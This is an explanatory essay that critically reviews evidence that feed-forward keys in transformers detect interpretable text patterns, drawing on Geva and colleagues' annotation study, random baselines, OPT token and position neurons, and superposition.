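# Evidence that the first-layer rows of transformer feed-forward layers detect interpretable input patterns

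## What a first-layer row is and what it would mean for it to detect a pattern

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It alternates attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, with feed-forward layers, which process each word position separately. The feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), yet most early research on how transformers work concentrated on attention. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) set out to explain what the feed-forward layers do in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, which is usually cited as 2021, the year it appeared in conference proceedings.

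Each feed-forward layer begins with a matrix, a table of numbers. Geva and colleagues argued that every row of this matrix detects some pattern in the text, such as a particular last word or a topic. When they collected the texts that most strongly activate a sample of rows, people could name at least one pattern for every row in the sample. But "detect" can cover four different claims, and a list of top-ranked texts bears directly on only one of them.

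### The feed-forward layer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then predicts the next token from the ones so far. A prefix is the text from the first token up to some position, so the sentence "I love dogs" contains three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".

At each position the model holds a vector, a list of *d* numbers. It starts as a learned vector for the current token, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. By the tenth layer, the vector at "dogs" is the learned vector for "dogs" plus everything earlier layers added at that position.

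A feed-forward layer takes a rescaled copy of this vector, **x**, and computes

FF(**x**) = f(**x**·Kᵀ)·V

Here K and V are matrices with *d*ₘ rows and *d* columns each, and f is a non-linear function that acts on each number separately. Geva and colleagues studied a model from Baevski and Auli's *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* (2018). In this model, f is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The model has 16 layers, with *d* = 1,024 and *d*ₘ = 4,096, so K has 65,536 rows across all layers. The equation omits the biases, constants that the real layer adds before and after the ReLU. A bias before the ReLU shifts the point at which a row becomes active.

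The same computation, row by row, is a sum:

FF(**x**) = Σᵢ f(**x**·**k**ᵢ) **v**ᵢ

The row **k**ᵢ of K is a key, and the row **v**ᵢ of V is its value. The number f(**x**·**k**ᵢ) is the key's activation, or in the terms of Geva and colleagues its memory coefficient. A key, its activation and its value together make up one neuron. (In the gated layers of many newer models, which *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) writes out, each neuron has two first-layer rows and multiplies their results.)

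In a toy example with invented numbers, *d* is 3 and the layer has two neurons, with keys **k**₁ = (1, 1, 0) and **k**₂ = (0, 1, 1) and values **v**₁ = (0, 1, 3) and **v**₂ = (2, 0, −1).

| Input **x** | **x**·**k**₁ | **x**·**k**₂ | Activations after ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −2) | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 1 − 2 = −1 | 2 and 0 | 2**v**₁ = (0, 2, 6) |
| (−1, 2, −1) | −1 + 2 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 and 1 | **v**₁ + **v**₂ = (2, 1, 2) |

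For the input (1, 1, −2), the neuron with key **k**₂ contributes nothing, and the layer adds twice **v**₁ to the residual stream. For the input (−1, 2, −1), both neurons contribute equally.

### Why a row might count as a detector

The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Both inputs in the table have length √6, so (1, 1, −2) gives **k**₁ the higher activation only because it points more nearly in that key's direction. Inputs in real models also have nearly equal lengths, because a step called layer normalisation rescales the vectors between layers to a mean of zero and a standard length, as *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues, 2019) describes. Inputs for different prefixes therefore differ mostly in direction, and a key's activation measures how well the input's direction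 matches its own.

Researchers speak of an input matching a first-layer row, or key, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still describes the key as measuring how well the input fits a learned pattern. But the mathematics guarantees only a match with a direction in a 1,024-dimensional space. Experiments have to show whether that direction corresponds to anything a reader would recognise in the text. The match can also be very loose, because a ReLU neuron without a bias has a positive activation for every input within 90 degrees of its key, which is half of all possible directions.

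Although the layer works on one position at a time, a row can respond to more than the current token because attention has already changed **x**. Elhage and colleagues explain that attention takes information from the residual stream of one token and adds it to the stream of another. In Baevski and Auli's model, attention comes first in every block of layers, so even the lowest feed-forward layer receives vectors with some context mixed in.

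In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found neurons in the Pythia family of language models that are active on "social security" and mostly inactive when only one of the two words is present. Another neuron is active on the keyword "return" in code written in the programming language Go, but not in other programming languages. However, no row in Pythia's lowest feed-forward layer can detect a two-token phrase, because Pythia's attention and feed-forward layers run in parallel and the lowest feed-forward layer therefore receives only the current token.

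Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key captures a particular pattern or set of patterns in the prefix, and that its value represents the distribution of tokens that follows the pattern. In their example, a key is active on prefixes that describe a period of time and end in "a", and its value favours "while" as the next token. The claim about keys could hold even if values bore little relation to their keys.

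Geva and colleagues call the key-value pairs memories because the equation is nearly that of a "neural memory", an earlier design that looks up stored values by comparing an input with stored keys. The only difference is that a neural memory scales the activations to sum to one. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had noticed the resemblance in 2019. They built a transformer with stored key-value vectors inside its attention layers and no feed-forward layers, and it performed competitively. As Geva and colleagues remark, that experiment gives little evidence about what the pairs in an ordinary transformer store.

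### Four claims in one word

Imagine a row, loosely modelled on a real one that Geva and colleagues print in full. The 25 prefixes in a large corpus that activate it most all end in the word "press". It is also weakly active on sports reports. Someone who says that this row detects "press" might mean any of the following:

- *Top-example coherence*: the inputs that activate the key most share a pattern that people can name.
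- *Selectivity*: the key is active only when the named pattern is present.
- *Sensitivity*: the key is active whenever the named pattern is present.
- *Causal use*: changing the key's activation changes the model's behaviour in the way the named pattern implies.

These properties can differ widely, as some invented counts show. Suppose 1,000 prefixes in the corpus end in "press", and the row is active on 800 of them and on 7,200 prefixes from sports reports that end in other words. Its coherence is perfect, 25 out of 25. Its sensitivity is 80%. Its selectivity is 10%, since only 800 of the 8,000 prefixes that activate it show the pattern. If the row counts as active only above a higher level that excludes every sports report and leaves 300 of the "press" prefixes, selectivity rises to 100% and sensitivity falls to 30%. The row itself is the same in both cases, so a figure for sensitivity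 or selectivity means little without the cut-off that produced it. Each weak activation still adds a small multiple of the value to the layer's output, so one cannot simply dismiss the weak activations as noise.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they say that a brain response represents something. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) distinguish sensitivity, specificity, invariance to other features, and functionality, which means that the rest of the brain uses the response. They warn that if experimenters only show apples that redden as they ripen, a response that tracks colour may seem to track ripeness. Similarly, if most of the imagined row's 25 prefixes came from articles about video games, in which players press buttons, we could not tell from the list whether the word or the subject drives the activation.

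A study tests **coherence** when it ranks the texts in a corpus by activation and asks people, or another language model, what the top ones have in common. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show why more than one description can pass this test. Their example is a neuron that is active on pictures of pets, tried on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The three images that activate it all show pets, which are also animals, so "pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score. Only the images that don't activate the neuron can separate the two descriptions. Likewise, "ends in press" and "ends in an English word" would both score 25 out of 25 for the imagined row.

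Testing **selectivity** requires inputs from the whole range of activations, including weak ones. Geva and colleagues found that a typical prefix activates between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. The average neuron is therefore active on between 10% and 50% of all prefixes, far more than could end in any one noun. If "active" means anything above zero, the average neuron cannot be selective for a pattern that narrow, though particular neurons might be. A neuron's highest-activating examples can hide its lack of selectivity. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in a small Pythia model that is polysemantic, meaning that it is active on many unrelated word sequences. In a run over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

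A sharper test of selectivity holds the token fixed and varies its role. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, does this for Python code. The method takes a neuron's average activation on a keyword in its proper role, such as the "for" that opens a loop, and subtracts its average activation on the same token in a comment, a string or some other role. It then divides the difference by the neuron's ordinary variation. For the imagined row, the equivalent test would compare activations on "press" the verb and "press" the news media.

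To measure **sensitivity**, texts have to be chosen because they contain the pattern, regardless of whether they activate the row. The 25 top prefixes can't be used because they were selected for activating it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model read 15 texts that activate a given unit and write 10 similar ones, then counted how many of the new texts activated it. Their units were features from sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that re-express a model's activations as a few active features out of many, but the procedure would also work for neurons. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated measure of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poorly written texts did not seem to be the cause, since human raters who did not know which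 texts were which judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the feature. Poor sensitivity was uncommon in this sample, but a high interpretability score did not rule it out.

Some studies test selectivity and sensitivity together. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, ask whether a neuron is active on all and only the strings that fit its description. They treat the description as a prediction of the activation, so their "precision" is sensitivity as defined here, and their "recall" is selectivity. Oikarinen and colleagues use the terms the same way. Gurnee and colleagues instead predict the pattern from the neuron, so their "precision" is selectivity and their "recall" is sensitivity.

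Reading activations cannot establish **causal use**. A neuron may carry information that the rest of the model does not use, which Huang and colleagues would call encoded but not used. To test for use, a researcher has to change the activation and watch the output. The simplest change is to set it to zero, which by the sum above removes only that neuron's multiple of its value from the layer's output. For the imagined row, one could do this on prefixes ending in "press" and see whether "conference" becomes a less likely next token. Huang and colleagues use a more exacting test. They run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but give the neuron the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year in a form the model uses, the answer should change to 2001. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, instead multiply a neuron's activation by a range of factors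 and rate how much more often the described concept appears in the text the model then generates. They report this score separately from three others based on activations alone, so a description can do well on those three and still fail this test.

The size of a causal effect depends heavily on the model. Gurnee and colleagues set a single neuron that is active on French text to zero. This raised the prediction error on French by 8% on average in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. A row in a large model may be a real part of how the model handles a pattern and still make almost no difference by itself. Experiments on groups of neurons can show stronger effects. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred feed-forward neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour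 on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. This is good evidence that the model uses those neurons together, but it does not establish that each row has a causal role on its own.

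## Human annotation of the texts that most activate each row

Geva and colleagues based their claim about keys on patterns shared by the prefixes that most activate each one. For each of 160 keys, they listed the top 25 prefixes, and a graduate student wrote down what the prefixes had in common.

### From 65,536 keys to 160 lists

The keys came from Baevski and Auli's 16-layer model, which has 247 million parameters and was trained on WikiText-103, about 100 million tokens from English Wikipedia. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016) describes the corpus as 23,805 articles that Wikipedia's editors rate "Good" and 4,790 rated "Featured", without the sections that were mainly lists. According to *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling*, the model has a vocabulary of about 260,000 words and symbols, so a token here is normally a whole word.

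Geva and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They drew ten keys at random from each layer.
2. They split the training text into sentences with spaCy, a standard language-processing tool. Each token ends one prefix, so the corpus yields some 100 million of them.
3. They computed each chosen key's activation on every prefix and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations for that key.
4. One graduate student in natural language processing read each list and looked for patterns that occur in at least three of the 25 prefixes.
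5. The student described every such pattern, labelled it shallow (a recurring word sequence, for example) or semantic (a recurring topic), and marked the prefixes that show it. A prefix could show several patterns or none.

The marks from the last step ensured that every pattern appeared in at least three prefixes. The coverage figures also come from these marks.

Geva and colleagues searched the training text because they assumed that the patterns stored in keys come from examples the model saw in training. They used single sentences to make the students' task easier. However, the model was trained on unbroken blocks of 512 or 3,072 tokens, depending on the version, and it uses text from well before the current sentence. Baevski and Auli report a test perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 18.70 when the model had 2,560 tokens of context before the words it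 had to predict, and 19.34 when it had none. Prefixes that start afresh with each sentence will therefore not show whether a key depends on the subject of the previous paragraph.

### What the students found

The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys, and 3.6 per key on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes matched at least one of these patterns, so an average list contained five to nine prefixes that matched none.

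These figures also give a rough estimate of how many prefixes each pattern covered. If 16 to 20 prefixes in a list show a pattern, and they are divided among 3.6 patterns with no overlap, each pattern covers about five prefixes. If each of those prefixes shows two patterns, the average rises to about ten. Either way, the typical pattern covers less than half of its list.

Geva and colleagues print three trigger examples for each of five keys. The table gives one for each:

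| Layer and key | Student's description | Label | A trigger example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, key 449 | Ends with "substitutes" | Shallow | "In German service, they were used as substitutes" |
| Layer 6, key 2546 | Military, ends with "base" or "bases" | Shallow and semantic | "Aircraft from all four carriers attacked the Australian base" |
| Layer 10, key 2997 | A "part of" relation | Semantic | "He was also a part of the Indian delegation" |
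| Layer 13, key 2989 | Ends with a time range | Semantic | "Weekend tolls are in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until" |
| Layer 16, key 1935 | TV shows | Semantic | "From the original NBC daytime version, archived" |

The examples for key 449 have little in common except the word "substitutes". In one, somebody refuses substitutes "for artistic reasons", and in another a sportsman comes off the substitutes' bench. The examples for key 1935 are all about the same subject, but no striking word appears in all of them.

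The keys in between are harder to sort. The three prefixes for key 2989 end in different words ("7", "until" and "to"), but each stops partway through a time range, before the closing time is complete. "Ends inside an unfinished time range" would describe them more exactly than the student's wording, and it is as much about form as about meaning. For key 2997, the printed prefixes all express membership of a team, a delegation or a list of films, and all contain the words "of the". That may be a coincidence, since few word pairs are more common in English, but it shows how much the choice between the two labels depended on judgement.

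Shallow patterns, often a shared last word, dominate the labels in layers 1 to 9. Semantic patterns become more prominent in layers 10 to 16, where the prefixes tend to come from similar contexts without an obvious similarity in wording. In a separate test, Geva and colleagues deleted single tokens from trigger examples and measured the change in activation, and the results were consistent with this trend.

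### Key 895 of layer 5

For one key, number 895 in layer 5, Geva and colleagues print all 25 prefixes with the student's marks. The student recorded a shallow pattern, "Ends with the word 'press'", and a semantic one, "Press/news related". Of the 25 prefixes, 18 have only the shallow pattern, one has only the semantic pattern, three have both and three have neither. The two patterns therefore cover 22 prefixes, or 88%, above the 65% to 80% reported for the sample.

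Twenty-one out of 25 is impressive coherence. No one could get such a list by drawing sentences from Wikipedia at random. But the student's two patterns are not the only way to divide the list. Here are the same prefixes grouped by the sense of their last word:

| Last word | Prefixes | Marked "press/news related" | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "press", a verb | 10 | 0 | "The player is able to press" |
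| "press", the news media | 10 | 3 | "Groening told the press" |
| "press", a wrestling move | 1 | 0 | "Crush used his size advantage to perform a Gorilla press" |
| "news" | 1 | 1 | "Hard to go back to the game after that news" |
| "switched" | 2 | 0 | "Leto switched" |
| "game" | 1 | 0 | "Space Gun was well received by the video game" |

The shallow pattern groups the verb "press" with a noun that has a quite different meaning. The even split between the two senses would be natural if the key were active on the string "press" in any role. The key could also be active on two separate things, pressing buttons and the news media, that happen to share the word. The printed list does not include activations, so readers cannot check whether one sense activates the key more strongly than the other.

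By contrast, the student applied the semantic pattern to too few prefixes. "The company receives bad press" is marked, but seven other prefixes that refer to the news media or press events are not, including "In the buildup to the game, the press" and "At the post-match press". Marking those seven would bring the semantic pattern to 11 prefixes and raise its share of the list from 16% to 44%. Each layer's breakdown is based on 250 prefixes, so this change alone would move nearly 3% of layer 5's prefixes from "shallow" to "shallow and semantic".

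A second reader might have recorded a pattern that the student left out. Twelve of the 25 prefixes contain "player", "game", "match" or a closely related word, as in "It requires players to press" and "At post-game press". That is four times the minimum for a pattern, and the twelve include the sentence about *Space Gun*, which has no mark. But as with the imagined row in the previous section, the list cannot show whether mentions of games help activate this key or merely tend to accompany the word.

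Under the three-prefix rule, the two prefixes that end in "switched" are one short of a pattern. Two of the 21 "press" prefixes are the same words, "she decides not to press", with and without a capital letter. Repeated text in the corpus can therefore help a pattern reach three prefixes, although "press" would easily have passed without the duplicate.

### What 160 out of 160 implies

A perfect score in a sample does not guarantee a perfect score in the whole model. Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a small trial suffers a side effect, and Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the calculation. Suppose a share π of all keys has no pattern. The chance that *n* randomly drawn keys all have one is then (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for π gives

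π = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. For *n* = 160 the limit is 1.9%, or about 1,200 of the 65,536 keys. Because Geva and colleagues drew their keys at random, and did not pick the ones with attractive lists, the result does carry over to the rest of this model within that margin.

For a single layer, with only ten keys sampled, the limit is 26%, so the sample is consistent with more than 1,000 of the layer's 4,096 keys lacking a pattern. The trend from shallow to semantic labels is more reliable than a figure for one layer because it compares a pool of 90 keys with a pool of 70.

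This analysis takes the students' verdicts at face value. Strictly, the 1.9% is an upper limit on the share of keys for which a student following these instructions would report no pattern. How informative it is about the keys depends on how often the same student would report a pattern in 25 unrelated prefixes. If they nearly always would, a perfect score is very weak evidence that the keys detect patterns.

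### How easily three prefixes agree

The students did not read any lists of random prefixes, so the experiment does not provide this figure. They also did not read any lists generated from random directions in the model's vector space, a control that later researchers added.

Geva and colleagues relied on the three-prefix rule instead. They gave no reason for the number three in their December 2020 preprint, but in the version published in 2021 they wrote that a pattern in at least three prefixes "would strongly indicate a connection to the key", because it would be unlikely to occur if the sentences were drawn at random.

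This is correct for narrow patterns. If a word ends one prefix in 10,000, the chance that it ends three or more of 25 random prefixes is about two in a billion. Even allowing for the many thousands of words that a student might notice, a shared rare ending such as "substitutes" is not a coincidence. For a word that makes up 5% of the text, roughly as common as "the", the chance is 13%, so a shared ending would be weak evidence.

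Broad topics, by contrast, can often recur by chance. If one sentence in ten is about some subject, 25 random sentences will include at least three about it 46% of the time. The student also does not have to name the subject in advance, which makes a match more likely. If every sentence in the corpus fell under one of twelve broad subjects, any 25 sentences would include at least three on the same subject, because two sentences on each would account for only 24. Real subjects don't divide a corpus so neatly, but "military" and "TV shows", which both appear among the published descriptions, are about this broad. A corpus of selected Wikipedia articles may well contain many sentences about both.

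*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) measured how often people see patterns in random text. Its annotators read sets of ten sentences, some chosen at random and others because they most activated a neuron in BERT, an earlier transformer from Google. They found patterns in 14% of the random sets and more than 80% of the others. The patterns in the random sets also covered fewer sentences. If the 14% rate applied to the lists of 25 prefixes, finding patterns in all 160 lists by luck would be practically impossible. But longer lists give patterns more opportunities to appear by chance, since ten sentences contain 120 different groups of three and 25 prefixes contain 2,300.

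A follow-up with the same lead author did include a random baseline, though for values. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues took 160 values from the same model and listed the 30 tokens to which each value gives the highest scores. Graduate students looked for concepts shared by at least four of the 30 tokens and could assign 55.1% of the tokens to one. For random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real values, they could assign 22.7%, and every concept they found was a group of names. Names make up a large part of this model's vocabulary, so they turn up together even in random lists. The real values clearly beat the baseline, but the baseline shows that the full 55.1% should not be counted as a finding about the model.

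By the same reasoning, the evidence from 2021 is strongest for lower layers, where the patterns are often specific words, and weaker for upper layers, where more of them are topics. A topic that covers 20 of 25 prefixes would still be convincing, and the students' marks could be used to separate such topics from those that cover only three. However, Geva and colleagues report coverage only for all patterns together, so readers cannot tell how many upper-layer patterns cover most of their prefixes and how many cover only a few.

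### Several patterns for one key

The rule also allowed a key to have any number of patterns, and the published averages, including the 3.6 patterns per key, do not show whether a key's patterns are related. They may be closely related, like "military" and "ends with 'base'" for key 2546, which could still detect one thing, military bases, that the student described with two patterns. Or a key may have three or four unrelated patterns with five or six prefixes each. Such a key is polysemantic, but its list would still count as a success.

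Geva and colleagues are not entirely consistent about their claim. They conjecture that a key captures "a particular pattern (or set of patterns)", but they also write that each key corresponds to a specific pattern. The data support the weaker claim, that a key may capture a set of patterns. A stricter test would have been to find the one description that fits the most prefixes for each key and count how many it fits. Key 895 would have scored 21 out of 25. The average key could not have scored nearly as high, because its patterns cover so few prefixes.

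### One reader per list

Only one student read each list, so agreement between readers can't be measured. The missing marks on key 895 suggest that a second reader would often have disagreed about which texts fit a pattern.

It is less clear whether a second reader would have disputed that a pattern existed. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, two people annotated every set, and they disagreed about whether there was any pattern for only 8% of neurons, compared with 38% of random sets. This suggests that readers can usually agree on whether a pattern exists. It is weaker evidence of agreement on the labels, which need a further decision about each pattern, and the trend across layers depends on the labels. Geva and colleagues do not report whether the students knew which layer a list came from. A student who knew, and who expected meaning to emerge in the upper layers, could have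 favoured "semantic" in doubtful cases such as the time ranges.

A second student could have read all 160 lists in only about 23 hours at the rate in the 2022 study of values, where one annotation took 8.5 minutes on average.

Verdicts can differ greatly between studies. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, also used a single annotator, who found a clear pattern for only 14 of 50 neurons in a newer model. The model, the instructions and the length of the lists also differed, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to the annotator.

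### The top of the range in a single model

At the activation rates given earlier, the average neuron is active on roughly 10 to 50 million of the corpus's 100 million prefixes, so its 25 trigger examples are at most one in 400,000 of the prefixes that activate it. They show where the activation peaks, and prefixes that activate the neuron less strongly may look quite different. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compares texts from the lower end, middle and upper end of a neuron's activations for a given concept, and reports that the content changes with activation strength. Its evidence for this is a small set of examples, but it is still a reason not to extend a description based on the top 25 prefixes to the millions below them.

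The trigger examples came from training text, so a key might also be highly active on some of them because the model memorised those sentences. When Geva and colleagues later counted how many neurons a typical prefix activates, they used text that the model had not trained on, to describe its ordinary behaviour and not the examples it "memorizes". They did not repeat the annotation of trigger examples on such text. A pattern like "ends with 'press'" would very probably appear there too, since so many different sentences show it. It is harder to be confident about a topic identified from three or four prefixes.

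All of this evidence comes from one small model and one kind of prose. Geva and colleagues expected their qualitative findings to hold for other transformers, including translation models, but left testing this to future work. *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* (2024) repeated the annotation on models of program code, with 50 trigger examples per key. Keys in the lower layers again matched keywords and short word sequences, and keys in the higher layers matched broader subjects such as images, mathematics and slicing (taking out part of a list). The trend is therefore not limited to Wikipedia, but the published tables show only three examples each for selected keys and give no success rate to compare with 160 out of 160.

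## How the patterns change from lower to upper layers

The students labelled most patterns shallow in layers 1 to 9 and more of them semantic in layers 10 to 16, but choosing between the labels often required judgement. Several studies have looked for the same shift in activations and weights, which avoids having to decide what counts as semantic. They confirm that lower layers contain neurons tied to particular words. They also suggest that the patterns do not shift steadily from words to meanings, because many neurons near the output again seem to be tied to single words, in this case the next word.

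### Deleting words from trigger examples

In the first such test, Geva and colleagues drew 1,600 keys at random, 100 from each layer, and took the 50 prefixes that most activated each key. For each of these 80,000 trigger examples, they measured how much the key's activation changed when they deleted the first token, the last token or a random one.

Deleting the last token affected the keys more than deleting the first, but its effect was smaller in upper layers than in lower ones. Geva and colleagues concluded that upper-layer keys depend less on shallow patterns, though they plotted these results without stating the size of the changes. Their annotated trigger examples illustrate the conclusion. "In German service, they were used as substitutes" no longer fits its layer-1 pattern once the last word is deleted, while "From the original NBC daytime version, archived", from layer 16, is still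 about television without "archived".

However, deleting the last token also moves the position where we read the activation. In "Groening told the press", we read it at "press" before the deletion and at "the" afterward. The model processes text from left to right, so its vector at "the" is the same whether or not "press" follows. Deleting "press" therefore amounts to reading the key's activation one word earlier in the original text. When we delete "Groening" instead, we still read the activation at "press", and only the context changes. We would expect the last word to matter more than the first, so we learn little about keys from this half of the result.

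The comparison between layers is more informative because the operation is the same in each. The activation of an upper-layer key tends to drop less from one word to the preceding word. A key that detects a topic would behave this way, since a topic lasts for many words. Any key, even a random direction, would also do so if the vectors at neighbouring positions became more alike as attention mixed more context into them. Running the test on random directions could have separated these explanations, but Geva and colleagues did not do this. Replacing the last word would also have been a cleaner test than deleting it, because a key that is as active on "Groening told the reporters" as on "Groening told the press" responds to the meaning rather than the specific word.

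They also report that the share of active neurons drops towards layer 10, where semantic patterns become more common than shallow ones in the students' labels. They note the coincidence but don't explain it. More selective keys would lower the share, but so would a change in the biases.

### Neurons that detect single words

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either active or exactly zero, and they recorded only which of the two it was. On more than five million tokens of encyclopedia text, mathematics, online discussion and program code, they looked for token detectors, which are neurons that are active if and only if the current token is one of a few particular tokens. Their criterion has three parts:

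1. Between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.
2. Among these tokens, only those count on which the neuron is active at least 95% of the time.
3. The tokens that pass still account, together, for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.

Part 2 tests sensitivity and part 3 tests selectivity. Both use a cut-off of zero, so even weak activations count. This makes them much more demanding than looking for a pattern in the top 25 prefixes.

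The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 neurons that pass. One in layer 5 detects "weather" in several spellings (with and without a capital letter, for example), and one in layer 10 detects "he", "him" and "himself". So some lower-layer neurons are word detectors in a sense that the lists of trigger examples could not establish.

Single-word detectors are also rare. The 5,351 found are 0.23% of the model's roughly 2.36 million neurons (64 layers of 36,864), or 0.45% of those in the lower half, the only part Voita and colleagues searched. Including the detectors they found for particular two-word and three-word sequences would raise the share. Even so, the shallow labels of 2021 should not be taken to mean that a typical lower-layer key cleanly detects one word.

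The number of token detectors does not decline steadily with depth. In most of the smaller OPT models it rises over the first layers and then falls, while the models with 13 billion parameters or more have many detectors from the first layer. The detectors in the largest model cover over 10,000 tokens, but no more than about 1,500 in any one layer, and each layer mostly covers tokens that the layers below do not. The lower layers seem to cover different parts of the vocabulary, which is not what we would expect if each layer detected slightly more abstract patterns than the last.

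Voita and colleagues searched only the lower half of the layers, so their results cannot show that word detectors disappear higher up. They describe the upper half as more semantic, but they cite earlier research for this, including the 2021 study. Their own data confirm only that the lower layers detect lexical patterns.

The neuron for "he", "him" and "himself" also shows that a pattern can be both lexical and semantic, since these words share a meaning as well as a few letters. In *MemoryLLM*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer whose feed-forward layers receive only the vector for the current token, without any context. They grouped the tokens in the vocabulary by the neurons that each one activates. Even in the first layer, this produced groups such as punctuation marks, personal names and places, and the grouping was strong in all 24 layers, with a slight dip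 in the middle. A first-layer row can therefore respond to the meaning of a word. In an ordinary transformer, depth adds context, so the shift from shallow to semantic labels probably reflects a growing dependence on context more than a change from form to meaning.

### Neurons without a textual pattern

In another count, over more than 20 million tokens, Voita and colleagues found that many neurons were never active. These "dead" neurons make up more than 70% of some layers in the 66-billion-parameter model. They occur only in the first half of the network, where the remaining neurons are also active least often. The least active layers in OPT therefore come earlier, relative to the model's depth, than layer 10 of 16. Voita and colleagues suggest that a large model has more neurons than it needs in its lower layers because there are relatively few shallow patterns to detect, whereas the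 upper layers use all their neurons because they handle many fine-grained meanings.

A neuron that never activated in this sample might still detect something very rare. For a neuron with no activations in 20 million tokens, the formula used earlier for the 160 keys gives a 95% upper limit of about one activation per 6.7 million tokens. OPT's training text had 180 billion tokens, so if the sample were representative, a "dead" neuron could still have been active on up to 27,000 of them, which is more than enough for a list of 25 trigger examples.

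A neuron that is never active on any text detects nothing, but the 2021 procedure would still produce a list of prefixes for it. Geva and colleagues ranked prefixes by their dot product with the key, and some prefixes rank highest even if every dot product is negative. These prefixes might well have something in common, so a coherent list does not guarantee that the neuron is ever active.

Other neurons in OPT do activate, but based on the token's position, whatever the text. To find them, Voita and colleagues measured the mutual information between whether a neuron is active and the token's position, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They used 2,048-token stretches of Wikipedia, mathematics problems and program code. Some neurons are active only within certain ranges of positions in all three kinds of text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such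 neurons have ranges that are shifted copies of one another and together cover every position. Position neurons in larger models follow less exact patterns and are typically active only before or after a certain position.

These neurons are a direct counterexample to the claim that every key captures a pattern in the text, because their keys detect a token's position, not its wording. The 2021 experiment was badly suited to finding them. It used single sentences, so few tokens appeared beyond the first several dozen positions, and a student looking for shared words or topics would have had no reason to count the tokens before the last one.

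The number of dead (never-active) neurons depends considerably on the model's design, and they are best treated as a property of some ReLU models. The OPT model with 350 million parameters has none, and its neurons are much less tied to particular tokens than those of the other OPT models. It applies layer normalisation after the attention and feed-forward blocks, while the others apply it before. The OPT results concern lower layers. In the middle layers of two newer models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, Ye and colleagues found that at least 99.9% of neurons were active at least once. These models also have gated neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative depending on the signs of two factors, so a neuron is much less likely to never have a positive activation.

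### Word combinations spread over many neurons

There are far more possible word pairs than tokens in a vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues found the "social security" neurons mentioned earlier in a search that covered 21 compound expressions whose words mean something different together.

Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that separated a two-word expression almost perfectly from pairs containing just one of its words. But on a much wider range of text, these neurons were polysemantic, and some unrelated word sequences activated them more strongly than the expression did. No single neuron responded only to "social security", but the sum of the activations of three neurons from one layer distinguished it almost perfectly from all other word combinations that they observed.

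For example, suppose neurons A, B and C each have an activation of 2 on "social security". A also has an activation of 4 on "olive oil", B 3 on "jet lag" and C 5 on "prime factors". Their activations sum to 6 on "social security" and to at most 5 on anything else. This works because only one word pair can end at any position, so the neurons' other patterns never add to the sum at the same time. A layer with many neurons can use this arrangement, called superposition, to represent far more word pairs than it has neurons.

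In this example, the top of neuron A's list would be full of "olive oil". A reader would correctly label the pattern shallow but would not see that the neuron also helps to represent "social security". The students' labels for lower layers may therefore be right about the *kind* of pattern but leave out much of what each row detects.

Researchers call this joining of tokens detokenisation, because it undoes the splitting of text into tokens. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), the term goes back to a 2022 study that found neurons active on "Libertarian", which the model had received as "Libert" and "arian". Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that early attention layers concentrate on the previous five tokens more than later layers do, which fits this idea.

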